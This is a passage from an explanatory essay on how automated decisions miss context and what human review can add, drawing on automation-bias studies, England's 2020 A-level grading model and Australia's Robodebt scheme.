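# Human control of algorithmic decisions that turn on context

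## How automated decisions miss context, and what a human can add

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make, or help make, decisions about people that officials and professionals used to make alone, such as who gets a loan, a university place, a welfare payment or a visit from an inspector. Some of this software applies rules that a programmer wrote. Much of it is statistical and estimates the answer for a new case from the pattern in many old ones. Such systems are fast and consistent, and on many prediction tasks they make fewer mistakes than people do. But they go wrong when the right answer depends on a circumstance that the software had no information about or did not weigh properly. The usual remedy is to give a person some control over the result, and how well that works depends on what the person knows and has the power to change.

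A hypothetical housing association, a non-profit landlord, receives 10,000 applications a year for its flats and uses a statistical system to accept or refuse them. One applicant, Marta, has five months of unpaid rent on her file from two years ago, and the system refuses her. She spent those five months in hospital after a road accident. Her insurer has since paid the whole debt, and she had never missed a payment before. A caseworker who knew all this would probably have accepted her, but the application form has no place to record it.

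Marta's accident is *context*, meaning a fact about a person's circumstances or the setting of an act that changes what the right decision is. *Context-blindness* is a system's failure to take account of such a fact, because it either lacks the fact or weighs it wrongly. Refusing her was an *automated decision* because it took effect without a person judging her case. If the software had only printed a number beside her name and left the choice to a caseworker, that would have been *decision support*. The number would typically be a *risk score*, which ranks people by their predicted chance of a stated event, in this case falling behind with the rent. Flagging Marta as a bad risk is a *false positive*, meaning the system flagged a case it should not have, and passing an applicant who then stops paying is a *false negative*.

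### Four causes of context-blindness

At least four different faults could lie behind a refusal like Marta's, and a better model would cure some of them and not others.

In the story, nobody recorded Marta's accident. A larger model working from the same forms would also refuse her, because any model treats applicants with identical files the same way, however different their lives. More input can help. Current language models can read long documents, so the association could let Marta attach a letter and her discharge papers to her file. Some systems can also query other databases or send the applicant questions. But a model still works only from what people supply or let it retrieve, and Marta has to realise that the accident matters and be willing to disclose it. A caseworker who has only the form is limited in the same way, and she gains an advantage over the software when she telephones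 someone to find out more.

Suppose instead that the form does have a box for long hospital stays, and that six of the association's 40,000 past tenants ticked it. Six cases are too few for a system that learns only from past tenants to work out reliably how far a hospital stay excuses a debt. Better models do help here, because developers train language models on an enormous range of text, much of it about accidents, wages and debts, so these models don't have to learn the connection from six tenancies. But they can still give the hospital stay the wrong weight. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), a study of how physicians judge diagnostic reasoning by language models, gives the example of a model that suggested a large-volume infusion for acute kidney injury after heart failure. Extra fluid can rescue kidneys that are short of blood, but a weak heart may be unable to cope with it. One example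 doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that a model with wide medical knowledge may still suggest the usual treatment when an unusual fact should override it.

A system can also have every relevant fact and predict the wrong thing. The association wants tenants who will keep their homes and live decently beside their neighbours, but no database records that. It does have a record of whether each earlier tenant missed a payment in the first year, so its developers train the system to predict missed payments. This is a *proxy target*, a measurable event that a system predicts in place of what the decision is really about. Marta, who is still convalescing, might well be late with the rent once and then stay for twenty years. A better model would predict missed payments more accurately, but it would not close the gap between missed payments and good tenancies; that is the job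 of whoever chooses the target.

Finally, the standard itself may require judgement. The association's charter tells it to allocate flats fairly, but two caseworkers who agree on every fact can disagree about whether it is fair to count a debt that came from an accident, or whether an applicant's need should outweigh her record. Words like "merit" and "harm" lead to similar disagreements. A language model can apply a written standard and lay out the arguments for a different one, but more accurate predictions do not settle which standard should hold. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, argues that decision-support systems are inadequate where a decision has to consider ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods, and gives justice as the example. That is more a position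 than a finding, and people do not always judge such matters well either. However, an official has the recognised authority to choose and the duty to answer for the choice. People disagree on moral grounds about how much that should count.

### Meehl's broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American clinical psychologist, made the best-known argument for letting people depart from a formula, though he mostly thought they shouldn't. In a 1954 book, he compared clinicians' forecasts with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did as well or better. He also described a case in which a formula would obviously fail. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.9 that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken his leg, any sensible person would abandon that estimate.

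The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare that perhaps nobody had one in a sample of a few hundred evenings. The forecaster knows that immobilising injuries keep people at home, and he can apply that knowledge even to an event that his data never contained. Marta's second possible trouble, the near-empty box on the form, is a gap of this kind, and knowledge that fills it is the clearest thing a human can add to a statistical system.

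The example is also about as favourable to the human as possible. The fact is certain, it nearly settles the matter by itself, and its importance is obvious. Most reasons for an *override*, a decision that departs from the system's recommendation, are weaker. A caseworker may feel that an applicant is dependable, or remember a similar case that ended badly. Meehl warned that people see broken legs too often, and that when they are free to make exceptions, they make many that leave the forecast worse. In decades of later comparisons with clinicians, formulas have been modestly more accurate on average, though the difference varies with the kind of prediction and how much information each side had.

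One objection to Meehl's whole approach is that a group's rate is not an individual's probability. Gordon Allport, a psychologist whom Meehl quotes in the book, denied that an 80% reoffending rate among delinquents from broken homes gives a particular delinquent an 80% chance of reoffending. This seems logically right, since the same boy belongs to many groups, each with its own rate. But an official who decides thousands of cases must follow some policy, and ignoring the 80% rate will usually produce more errors unless the official has a better fact to use instead. Each person's uniqueness is a reason to look for such a fact, like the broken leg in Meehl's example, but it doesn't show that the official has found one.

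### Forms of human control

"Human control" covers several quite different jobs. They differ in what the person knows and in who holds the *decision right*, the recognised power to settle an outcome as opposed to advising on it or checking it afterwards. In the housing association they would look like this:

- A caseworker decides with advice. She reads the file, perhaps interviews Marta, looks at the risk score and makes up her own mind. The decision right is hers.
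- A caseworker approves each output. The system proposes a refusal, and she confirms or rejects it before it takes effect. On paper she has the same power as before, but she may have less than a minute for each file and a screen that shows only what the system already had.
- A caseworker handles exceptions. The software settles routine applications and passes on those where its estimate is uncertain, or those that fall into a category on a list. Marta reaches a person only if somebody foresaw her kind of case or the score landed near the line. A confident mistake goes straight through.
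- A panel hears appeals. An *appeal* is a request by the affected person to have a decision looked at again, and Marta can bring the missing fact with her. She has to know roughly why the system refused her, and she needs the time and confidence to object. Nobody appeals against a mistaken acceptance.
- The board sets the rules. It chooses what the system predicts, where the cut-off lies, what evidence counts and whether to use the system at all. It never meets Marta, yet a change in the proxy target or the standard would reach every applicant in her position.

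*Human review* is a person's check of a system's output before or after it takes effect. It includes approving outputs, handling exceptions and hearing appeals. Which form of human control helps depends on the fault. An appeal works well when nobody recorded a relevant fact, because the person appealing knows it. It helps much less when the system has a bad proxy target, meaning that it predicts a poor substitute for the outcome that matters. A panel can correct one refusal, but the system can make the same error the next day.

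Putting a person in the process guarantees little by itself. Barot, referring to the European Union's AI Act, writes that oversight must let the person detect errors, depart from the output or interrupt the system if it is to be more than a formality. For what lawyers call *meaningful human involvement*, the person must have the information, competence and authority to change the outcome, and must use them. Experimental evidence casts doubt on whether people do use them.

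### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a system's output despite available evidence that the output is wrong. It leads people to overlook problems the system did not flag and to act on its bad advice. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and note that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

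Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, because researchers there can often tell which answer was right. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing a language model's answer with its cited sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. With the model's help, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

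Twenty-three out of 736 decisions is about 3%, but the rate is much higher among the cases where bias could do this kind of damage, those in which the physician began with the right answer and the model gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of these 48 cases, or about 35%. They did so in 15 of 23 cases where they thought a cited source supported the model, but in only 2 of 25 where no source seemed to. Chanda and colleagues do not call this blanket deference, since the physicians kept the right answer in almost two thirds of the 48 cases. The link with citations is a correlation, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the source more generously. Even so, it fits a worrying pattern in which the reviewer relies on evidence that the system itself selected.

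Other trials give both higher and lower figures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included the critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model; about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. That group scored 73.3% against 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm done by bad advice but not whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the researchers planted the errors themselves, and a newer model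 could have presented them just as fluently.

At the low end, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted a wrong AI suggestion, and made a worse diagnosis as a result, in only 12 of 5,264 observations. This overall rate is weak evidence of how people respond to AI errors, because the displayed prediction was wrong only 120 times. When it was wrong, the pathologists seem to have followed it about one time in ten, which is still a good deal better than the dermatologists did.

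When people follow wrong algorithmic advice, time pressure may affect the size of their errors more than how often they make them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. The AI improved performance overall, but in about 7% of assessments an expert gave up a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI. A time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts relied more on the AI when they were short of time, and those with more professional experience relied on it less.

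In the most informative experiment on context-blindness, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers tables from company reports and asked them to check emissions figures that they were told an AI had extracted. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted several kinds of errors. The workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. In one table, the figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and accuracy fell to 21%. Missed context is much more like the rule errors than the swapped digits, because nothing on the page looks odd and the reviewer has to know what ought to be there. The workers had only a short tutorial, so trained caseworkers would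 presumably do better with the rules of their own field.

The same experiment tested some remedies. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no difference. Some workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also kept more correct figures, and accuracy hardly changed. Attitudes to AI mattered more than either remedy. People who distrusted AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures.

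Barot adds a reason that is more organisational than psychological. If an organisation holds the algorithm responsible for its decisions, staff take a personal risk by departing from it and none by following it. Some of what looks like automation bias may also be ordinary deference to advice. Barot describes an experiment in which physicians' diagnoses got better or worse with the quality of the advice, whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human. One possible explanation is that the physicians had not formed their own view before they saw the advice. That is an argument for having caseworkers write down their own answer before they look at the score, though the dermatologists did this and still gave way in a third of the cases that mattered.

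*Algorithm aversion*, the opposite tendency, is rejecting a system's output even when it is more accurate than a person's judgement. In forecasting experiments from 2015 that Barot summarises, Dietvorst and colleagues let participants watch an algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong. The participants then tended to prefer human forecasts, although the humans made up to twice as many errors. People seem to forgive a colleague's mistake more readily than a machine's. A housing association could easily have both problems, with one caseworker who confirms every score and another who stopped trusting the scores after the first absurd one.

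### The arithmetic of review

Suppose the association's system gets 500 of its 10,000 decisions wrong, and a reviewer checks every decision. She corrects 300 of the 500 errors, but she also sees some exceptions where there are none and overturns a share of the 9,500 correct decisions. Beck and colleagues call the errors she misses undercorrection and the correct decisions she overturns overcorrection.

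| Share of correct decisions overturned | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors missed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 2% | 190 | 200 | 390 |
| about 3.2% | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 5% | 475 | 200 | 675 |

A reviewer who is right about 95% of the sound decisions and catches most of the bad ones seems to be doing well, and she has raised the number of errors from 500 to 675. At 2% she brings it down to 390. In general, let $e$ be the system's error rate, $c$ the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and $w$ the share of correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the number of errors only if

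$$w < \frac{c\,e}{1-e}$$

which with $e = 0.05$ and $c = 0.6$ gives the break-even rate of about 3.2%. The threshold falls as the system improves. If the system makes 100 errors instead of 500 and the reviewer still catches 60% of them, she can afford to overturn only about 0.6% of the correct decisions before she does net harm. Better software therefore makes blanket review harder to justify, even when the reviewer is no worse than before.

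The result changes if she receives fewer, more doubtful cases. Suppose the association passes on only 1,000 applications, which contain 300 of the 500 errors. If she corrects 60% of those errors (180) and wrongly overturns 5% of the other 700 decisions (35), the total falls from 500 to 355. She could wrongly overturn a quarter of the 700 and still reduce the total. The benefit depends on whether the applications she receives contain a higher proportion of errors, and the software can't pick out errors caused by facts that nobody recorded. Appeals can, because applicants choose whether to appeal and some of them know exactly what the file left out.

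The sum counts all errors equally, which a landlord may not want to do. Refusing Marta a home is arguably worse than housing someone who later falls behind, and a reviewer who accepts two tenants who fall behind to avoid one wrongful refusal may be doing her job. The sum also depends on someone being able to count the errors. The association will find out which tenants stopped paying, but it never learns whether a refused applicant would have paid, so most of its mistakes about people like Marta don't appear in its data. Caseworkers who disagree about what is fair will also disagree about which of the 10,000 decisions were errors.

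## England's calculated exam grades of 2020

In the summer of 2020, about 275,000 pupils in England were waiting for grades in A-level exams they never sat. A levels are the subject exams that most English university applicants take at 18, usually in three subjects. Grades run from A* down to E, with a U for work below that. Universities make most of their offers months before results come out, on condition that the applicant gets particular grades, such as an A and two Bs, so an applicant can lose a place by falling one grade short in one subject.

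On 18 March 2020 the government announced that it was closing schools to most pupils because of the coronavirus pandemic and cancelling the summer exams. It told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to ensure that each pupil got the grade they would most likely have achieved and that the national spread of grades was similar to earlier years. The second instruction can be met even if any number of individual grades are wrong.

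### What schools submitted

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) is the technical report on what followed. For each pupil in each subject, the school sent the grade its teachers thought most likely to the exam board, which would normally have set and marked the papers. This section calls that grade the "teacher grade", though its official name was "centre assessment grade". The school also ranked the pupils within each grade, and the exam boards joined these lists into a single order for the whole class. Two members of staff signed off each set of judgements, and the head declared them correct.

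There was little else to use, because the courses had recently changed to put all the formal assessment at the end. Some pupils had finished coursework, but the exam boards had not checked the schools' marking of it.

Ofqual asked teachers to rank their pupils because people are better at comparing two pupils than at measuring one against an abstract standard. In its example, a teacher predicts grades from A* to E for six pupils, who then get A to U. The teacher ranked the pupils correctly even though each prediction was one grade too high. For most classes, Ofqual therefore used the teachers' rank order but determined the grades statistically.

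A rank order doesn't record how far apart the pupils are. A school's best physics pupil in ten years and the best pupil in an ordinary class are both ranked first. Their teachers knew the difference and could express it in the teacher grade, but except in small classes, that grade only helped determine the order.

### The standardisation model

The exam boards ran the same calculation for each subject at each school. It began with the grades the school's pupils had achieved in that subject in previous years, which for most A levels were 2017, 2018 and 2019. It then adjusted for whether the 2020 class was stronger or weaker than earlier classes, judging by their results in GCSEs, the exams pupils in England take at 16.

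For the adjustment, the exam boards used a national table. They sorted past A-level pupils into ten bands by average GCSE result and worked out what share of each band had reached each grade. In Ofqual's illustration, 36.1% of the top band achieved an A* in the subject, and 0.5% of the fifth band did. Applying the table to a school's earlier pupils gives the results they would have had if they had performed like similar pupils nationally. Applying it to the 2020 class gives a second figure of the same kind, and the difference between the two is the adjustment:

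$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

Here $j$ stands for the school and $k$ for the grade, and the other symbols have these meanings:

- $P_{kj}$ is the predicted share of the 2020 class at grade $k$ or higher.
- $c_{kj}$ is the share of the school's earlier pupils who achieved grade $k$ or higher.
- $q_{kj}$ is the share of the 2020 class that would reach grade $k$ or higher according to the national table.
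- $p_{kj}$ is the same national estimate for the school's earlier pupils.
- $r_j$ is the share of pupils whose GCSE results the exam boards could find, either in 2020 or in the earlier years, whichever share is lower. With no GCSE results at all, $r_j$ is zero and the prediction is simply the school's past record.

Ofqual works through an example class of 35 pupils. At this school, 6.7% of earlier pupils got an A*, the two national estimates are 6.5% and 5.2%, and $r_j$ is 0.89. The predicted share of A*s is 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2), or about 7.9%. That is 2.8 pupils out of 35, so the first three in the rank order get an A*. The next five get an A, and so on down the list. The pupil in 35th place gets a U, mainly because four of the school's 89 earlier pupils got one and the lowest grade goes to the pupil ranked last.

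Finally, the exam boards turned each pupil's position into a notional mark and set the grade boundaries nationally, so that the national grade totals were close to those predicted.

### A class of 20

Suppose Leah is the best of 20 pupils taking physics at a school where none of the 60 earlier candidates got an A*. The national table predicts A*s for 2% of those 60 candidates and 3% of Leah's slightly stronger class. If the exam boards have everyone's GCSE results, the predicted share for her class is 0 + 1 × (3 − 2), or 1%. One per cent of 20 pupils is 0.2 of an A*. Under the rounding rule, the first-ranked pupil gets an A* only if the class is predicted at least half of one, which for 20 pupils is a share of 2.5%. Leah therefore gets an A, regardless of the quality of her work or the grade her teachers submitted.

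A slightly lower national boundary could still have given Leah an A*. On the notional scale, each grade is 100 marks wide and an A* starts at 600. If the model predicts that a fifth of her class will get an A or better, her mark comes out at about 592. But whether the boundary was lowered would depend on the totals for the whole country, and again not on how well she knew physics.

Her own GCSE results hardly help. Even if they put her in the top band, they add at most 0.36 of an A* to the class's prediction, and she needs half, so she would also need classmates with strong results. Ofqual stresses that no pupil's earlier results dictated their grade, because the exam boards used them only to describe groups. This protects a pupil who did badly at 16 and has worked hard since, but it also means that an exceptional record counts for very little in an ordinary class.

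The school's record is also weak evidence. If each of the 60 earlier pupils had a 2% chance of an A*, there was still about a 30% chance that none of them would get one. The school may simply have been unlucky, but the formula applies its past results to Leah as if they reflected the teaching. Rounding makes this worse. Five schools like hers have a combined prediction of one A*, but none of their five best pupils receives it before any change to the national boundaries.

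Ofqual recognised the problem for one group, private candidates, who typically enter an exam through a school that has not taught them. There was no reason to expect them to perform as that school's pupils usually did, so Ofqual left them out of the calculation and fitted their grades in afterwards, between those of the pupils ranked just above and below them. Leah was an ordinary pupil of the school, so no special rule applied to her.

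### Small classes

A prediction from three or four former pupils would be almost worthless, so Ofqual made an exception for small classes. It measured size by an average that gives weight to the smaller of two numbers:

$$H = \left(\frac{0.5}{n_{2020}} + \frac{0.5}{n_{\text{past}}}\right)^{-1}$$

where $n_{2020}$ is the number of pupils in the 2020 class and $n_{\text{past}}$ is the total number in the earlier years. If $H$ was below 5, pupils got their teacher grades. If it was above 15, the statistical prediction settled the spread of grades. In between, the exam boards mixed the two, with the teachers' share shrinking as $H$ rose. A class of 8 with 24 predecessors has an $H$ of 12, which gives the teacher grades a weight of 30%. Leah's class has an $H$ of 30. For a class that stays the same size every year and has three years of records, $H$ is one and a half times the class size, so classes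 of three or fewer kept their teacher grades and classes of ten or more lost them.

Teachers tended to be generous, as Ofqual had expected, so pupils in small classes tended to benefit from keeping their teacher grades. About 72% of the schools and colleges that entered pupils for Latin had classes small enough to keep these grades in full, and the share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In mathematics, 9% of schools had classes that small, and the share of grades at A or above was 0.4 points higher than predicted.

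Ofqual had considered offsetting this generosity by lowering grades in larger classes until the national totals fitted. It decided against this because pupils in large classes would have been marked down for the luck of pupils in small ones. They were still at a disadvantage when competing with pupils from small classes for the same university course.

Independent schools, which charge fees, seem to have gained from the exception. Their share of grades at A or above rose from 43.9% in 2019 to 48.6%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points. State comprehensives gained 2.0 points and sixth-form and further education colleges 0.3. Small classes are the likely explanation, but Ofqual's figures by type of school don't isolate the effect of class size, and such gains vary from year to year. Relative to their 2019 shares, though, comprehensives gained about as much as independent schools, roughly a tenth,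 while the colleges gained almost nothing.

### Lowered grades and the limits on appeals

Across all A levels, the calculated grade was lower than the teacher grade in 39.1% of cases, the same in 58.7% and higher in 2.2%. Most of the reductions were by one grade, and Ofqual pointed out that 96.4% of results were within one grade of what teachers had submitted. But a one-grade reduction could still lose an applicant an offer, and about 25,000 results were two or more grades lower.

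Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) compares teacher grades with calculated grades by the deprivation of pupils' neighbourhoods. The reduction from teacher grades to calculated grades was larger for better-off pupils at A and A*, and for poorer pupils at lower grades.

Leah would presumably have liked to appeal, using her coursework and a mock exam as evidence. Ofqual's (2020) privacy statement on the grading describes an appeal for schools that believed an exam board had applied the model incorrectly, but in Leah's case the board had made no mistake. Ofqual had also told schools not to disclose teacher grades or ranks to pupils before the results, to protect staff from pressure. A dissatisfied pupil could sit the real exam in the autumn or the following summer. The exam would have supplied the missing evidence about Leah, but too late for a degree course starting in September.

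### Ofqual's case that people made the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which applied in Britain at the time, restricts decisions with serious effects on people when they are "based solely on automated processing". In its privacy statement, Ofqual accepted that the process had automated elements but denied that the grades fell under this rule. Teachers had supplied grades and a rank order, and the model could not change the rank order. Officers at the exam boards would review the outcomes and could refuse to sign them off.

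The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection authority, put Ofqual's position more strongly. According to its statement, reported by Computer Weekly, Ofqual claimed that automated decision-making did not take place at all. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in its commentary *Potential data protection challenges to A level results*, found this claim hard to reconcile with the privacy statement. The two are perhaps compatible, since a process with automated parts may still end in a human decision.

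Leah's A was an automated decision in the same sense as Marta's refusal, even though her teachers' work went into it. Her teachers decided her place in the rank order but not the grade it would earn. The officers checked whole subjects and, where something looked odd, individual schools. They could withhold an entire set of results, but that is very different from judging one pupil's physics.

According to IT Pro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*, the campaign group Foxglove backed a legal challenge alleging that the grading profiled individuals unlawfully and that the decisions were irrational, discriminatory and contrary to Ofqual's own objectives. The government backed down before a court had ruled.

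### The reversal of August 2020

A-level results came out on 13 August, and after four days of protest the government abandoned the calculated grades. Each pupil then received the higher of the teacher grade and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review of all four UK systems, reports that the other parts of the United Kingdom had based their grades on similar inputs. Their regulators also dropped the models. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR’s review* cites "significant inconsistencies" in the results as the reason.

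Leah gets her A* under the new rule, provided that her teachers had put her down for one. So do a great many others:

| A-level grades in England | A* | A or above | B or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 results | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% |
| 2020 calculated grades | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% |
| 2020 teacher grades | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% |

The final shares were at least as high as those in the last row, because pupils whose calculated grade was higher kept it. For comparison, the share at A or above changed by about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. Taking the higher of two uncertain estimates raises results even when neither is generous on its own, and the teacher grades clearly were generous.

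Teachers also tended to predict too high in earlier studies that Ofqual summarises, in which about half of predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low. Almost all the teachers whom Ofqual interviewed in 2020 said that they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day. This was not dishonest, but teachers at different schools probably did it to different degrees. There was no chance to train them to a common standard, so a pupil with strict teachers could get a lower grade than an equally good pupil with lenient ones.

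Teachers' rankings were more reliable, but perhaps not reliable enough for how Ofqual used them. In recent studies, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was between 0.76 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. If predictions and results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.8 means that about one in five pairs of pupils is in the wrong order. Some evidence also suggested that teachers' rankings had become less accurate since the reform of A levels, which removed exams taken during the course. If the model allowed a class three A*s, a pupil wrongly ranked fourth instead of third got a lower grade.

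### Fairness without individual evidence

The strongest argument for the model is its performance in tests. Ofqual tested 11 approaches on the 2019 results, and the one it chose was consistently among the most accurate. Excluding schools with fewer than ten candidates, it put more than 90% of pupils within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual also found no sign that the approach would meaningfully widen existing gaps between social or ethnic groups. It found that the chance of an exactly right grade was broadly similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking, where two competent examiners can disagree about a script.

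These tests assumed that the rank order was correct, so they left out one of the main sources of error in 2020. The comparison with marking also omits a difference that matters to pupils. A badly marked script is still the pupil's own work, and another examiner can re-mark it, whereas Leah's A came largely from the results of 60 other people. Even when errors of this kind cancel out on average, they affect some pupils more than others. An outstanding pupil at a school with modest past results is likely to get too low a grade, and a weak pupil at a school with excellent past results may well get too high a grade.

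A better model could have dealt with some of this. It might have treated a run of years without an A* as weak evidence and relied more on national results, or given some weight to an A* that teachers gave a first-ranked pupil. But, as with Marta's form, no model could have distinguished between two pupils with the same rank, the same GCSE results and equally successful schools. They differed in how well they could have done in an exam in June 2020, and nobody had a record of that. Teachers had the closest evidence, from essays, experiments and mock exams, but the model could not reliably distinguish an accurate A* from an optimistic one.

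The government's two instructions also conflicted, even for honest teachers. If ten pupils each have a 70% chance of a B and a 30% chance of a C, the most likely grade for each is a B, so a teacher who follows the first instruction submits ten Bs. In a real exam, about seven of them would get a B and three a C, so a model that follows the second instruction has to give three of them a C. If the rank order carries no information about which pupils would get a C, the teacher's grades will be correct for 7 pupils on average and the model's for about 5.8. The model matches the national distribution of grades but gets more individual grades wrong. Ranking helps only to the extent that teachers can tell which three pupils would have got a C.

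This effect, rather than wishful thinking, may explain some of the generosity in the teacher grades, though it can hardly explain all of it. It also means that "the fairest grade" had at least two meanings in 2020. For Leah it was the best estimate of what she would have achieved, while for a pupil who applied a year earlier or later with a harder-earned A, or who had strict teachers, it was a grade that meant the same for everyone. Ministers chose the second meaning in March and something closer to the first in August.

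The most promising remedy was probably to collect individual evidence in doubtful cases. For instance, examiners from outside the school could have read a pupil's existing work when the model and the teachers disagreed. Reviewing every result that had fallen by two or more grades would have meant about 25,000 cases. Leah had lost only one grade, and including all the results like hers would have added another 256,000 cases, with a few weeks left before term started.

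## Australia's automated welfare debts

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, the government did not know how much a welfare recipient had earned in a particular fortnight. The person had already earned that money, whereas Ofqual had to estimate the results of exams that never took place. The government compared yearly tax figures with benefit records and turned many of the differences into debts, often without asking the employer when the person had worked. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, concluded that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

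### From an officer's enquiry to a letter

Australian law bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so that someone who loses her wages gets help while she is without them. Recipients declared their earnings to Centrelink, the benefit service of the Department of Human Services. For some years before Robodebt, the department had compared those declarations with the yearly totals that employers reported to the tax office. According to the commission's overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers each year took the 20,000 or so files with the largest differences and the strongest signs of overpayment, checked them and contacted the recipients. If that didn't settle the matter, the officers required the employer to provide more specific payment details. The department could raise a debt only after that.

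In 2015 the department proposed to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three past financial years. Officers handling 20,000 files a year would have needed about 43 years to get through them. The government expected a package of welfare measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this proposal, and the savings depended on using as little staff time as possible.

Under the new process, the department wrote to the recipient and told her to go online to confirm or correct the employer's figure. If she didn't reply, agreed with the figure or couldn't explain the difference, the software spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights in the period and recalculated her benefit. Any apparent overpayment became a debt, often with a 10% penalty. The department could deduct the money from her current benefit, take her tax refund or send debt collectors.

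Officers had already reviewed the most suspicious files from those years, and the commission thought the officers had probably found most of the overpaid money. The remaining differences were therefore weaker grounds for demanding repayment, and they were now investigated much less.

### How averaging created false debts

Suppose Ruth works at a cannery for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and earns A$2,000 in each. The cannery closes, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. In this simplified system, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in the same fortnight. Ruth declares everything correctly and receives the amount she is entitled to. But her employer reports a single total of A$26,000 and gives the whole year as her period of employment.

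*Income averaging* divides that total by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. On an income of A$1,000, her benefit would be

$$500 - 0.5 \times (1000 - 100) = 50$$

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | None | A$500 |
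| Benefit due on averaged income | Not claimed | A$50 |
| False overpayment | None | A$450 |

Thirteen false overpayments of A$450 make a debt of A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. Ruth owes nothing.

If the cannery had reported that Ruth's job ended in December, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over only the fortnights she worked, when she had no benefit to repay. Employers did not have to give such precise dates. The department also had Ruth's own declarations of zero income, but it had made the employer's figure its primary source and could act on it without confirmation from anyone.

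Averaging does no harm when someone earns the same amount every fortnight. Officers sometimes used it before Robodebt, usually after the recipient agreed that the average matched her real earnings. It can also miss an overpayment. Someone who is on benefit all year and conceals A$200 of wages every second fortnight is overpaid A$50 in each of those 13 fortnights, a total of A$650. Her averaged income is A$100 a fortnight, so the calculation shows no debt.

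The department had evidence of the problem before the government approved the scheme. In 2014 its staff compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones and found that just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't measure how large the differences were, but the commission took it as proof that averaging was overwhelmingly inaccurate.

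The software also had ordinary bugs. It sometimes failed to match an employer's name and counted the same wages twice, or deleted income that a recipient had already declared. More testing could have fixed those faults. But the averaging worked as intended, and any officer could have done the arithmetic on paper. Officers ran a manual version from July 2015, before the online system was ready, and they also relied on the employer's figure when a recipient didn't respond. Using people instead of software made little difference while they followed the same rule.

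### The shifted burden of proof

Ruth knows when the cannery closed, but to correct the mistake she can only ask the cannery for its payroll records. The officer who used to make the enquiry could legally require them. Some recipients' former employers had gone out of business or wouldn't help, and other recipients were embarrassed to tell a former boss that they had claimed benefits. The department was asking about wages from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months.

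Ruth also has to understand why the department is asking. Many recipients confirmed the yearly figure because they had earned that amount. Nobody warned them that the department would spread it over fortnights when they had no work, so an honest answer could create the debt. The debt notice didn't explain the calculation, which made it hard to see what to challenge.

In two pilots in 2015, about 60% of the 2,600 recipients did not respond to the department's letters, far more than officials had assumed in the budget. The department was writing to addresses it had kept for years and to online accounts that people no longer checked. To push people online, it left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters, and it told officers to direct callers online too. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the first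 online version of the scheme.

Officials defended averaging as a "last resort" that the department used when people had not taken their chance to respond. This defence doesn't show that the resulting debts were real. People may not respond because they have something to hide, but they may also have moved house or be unable to use the website.

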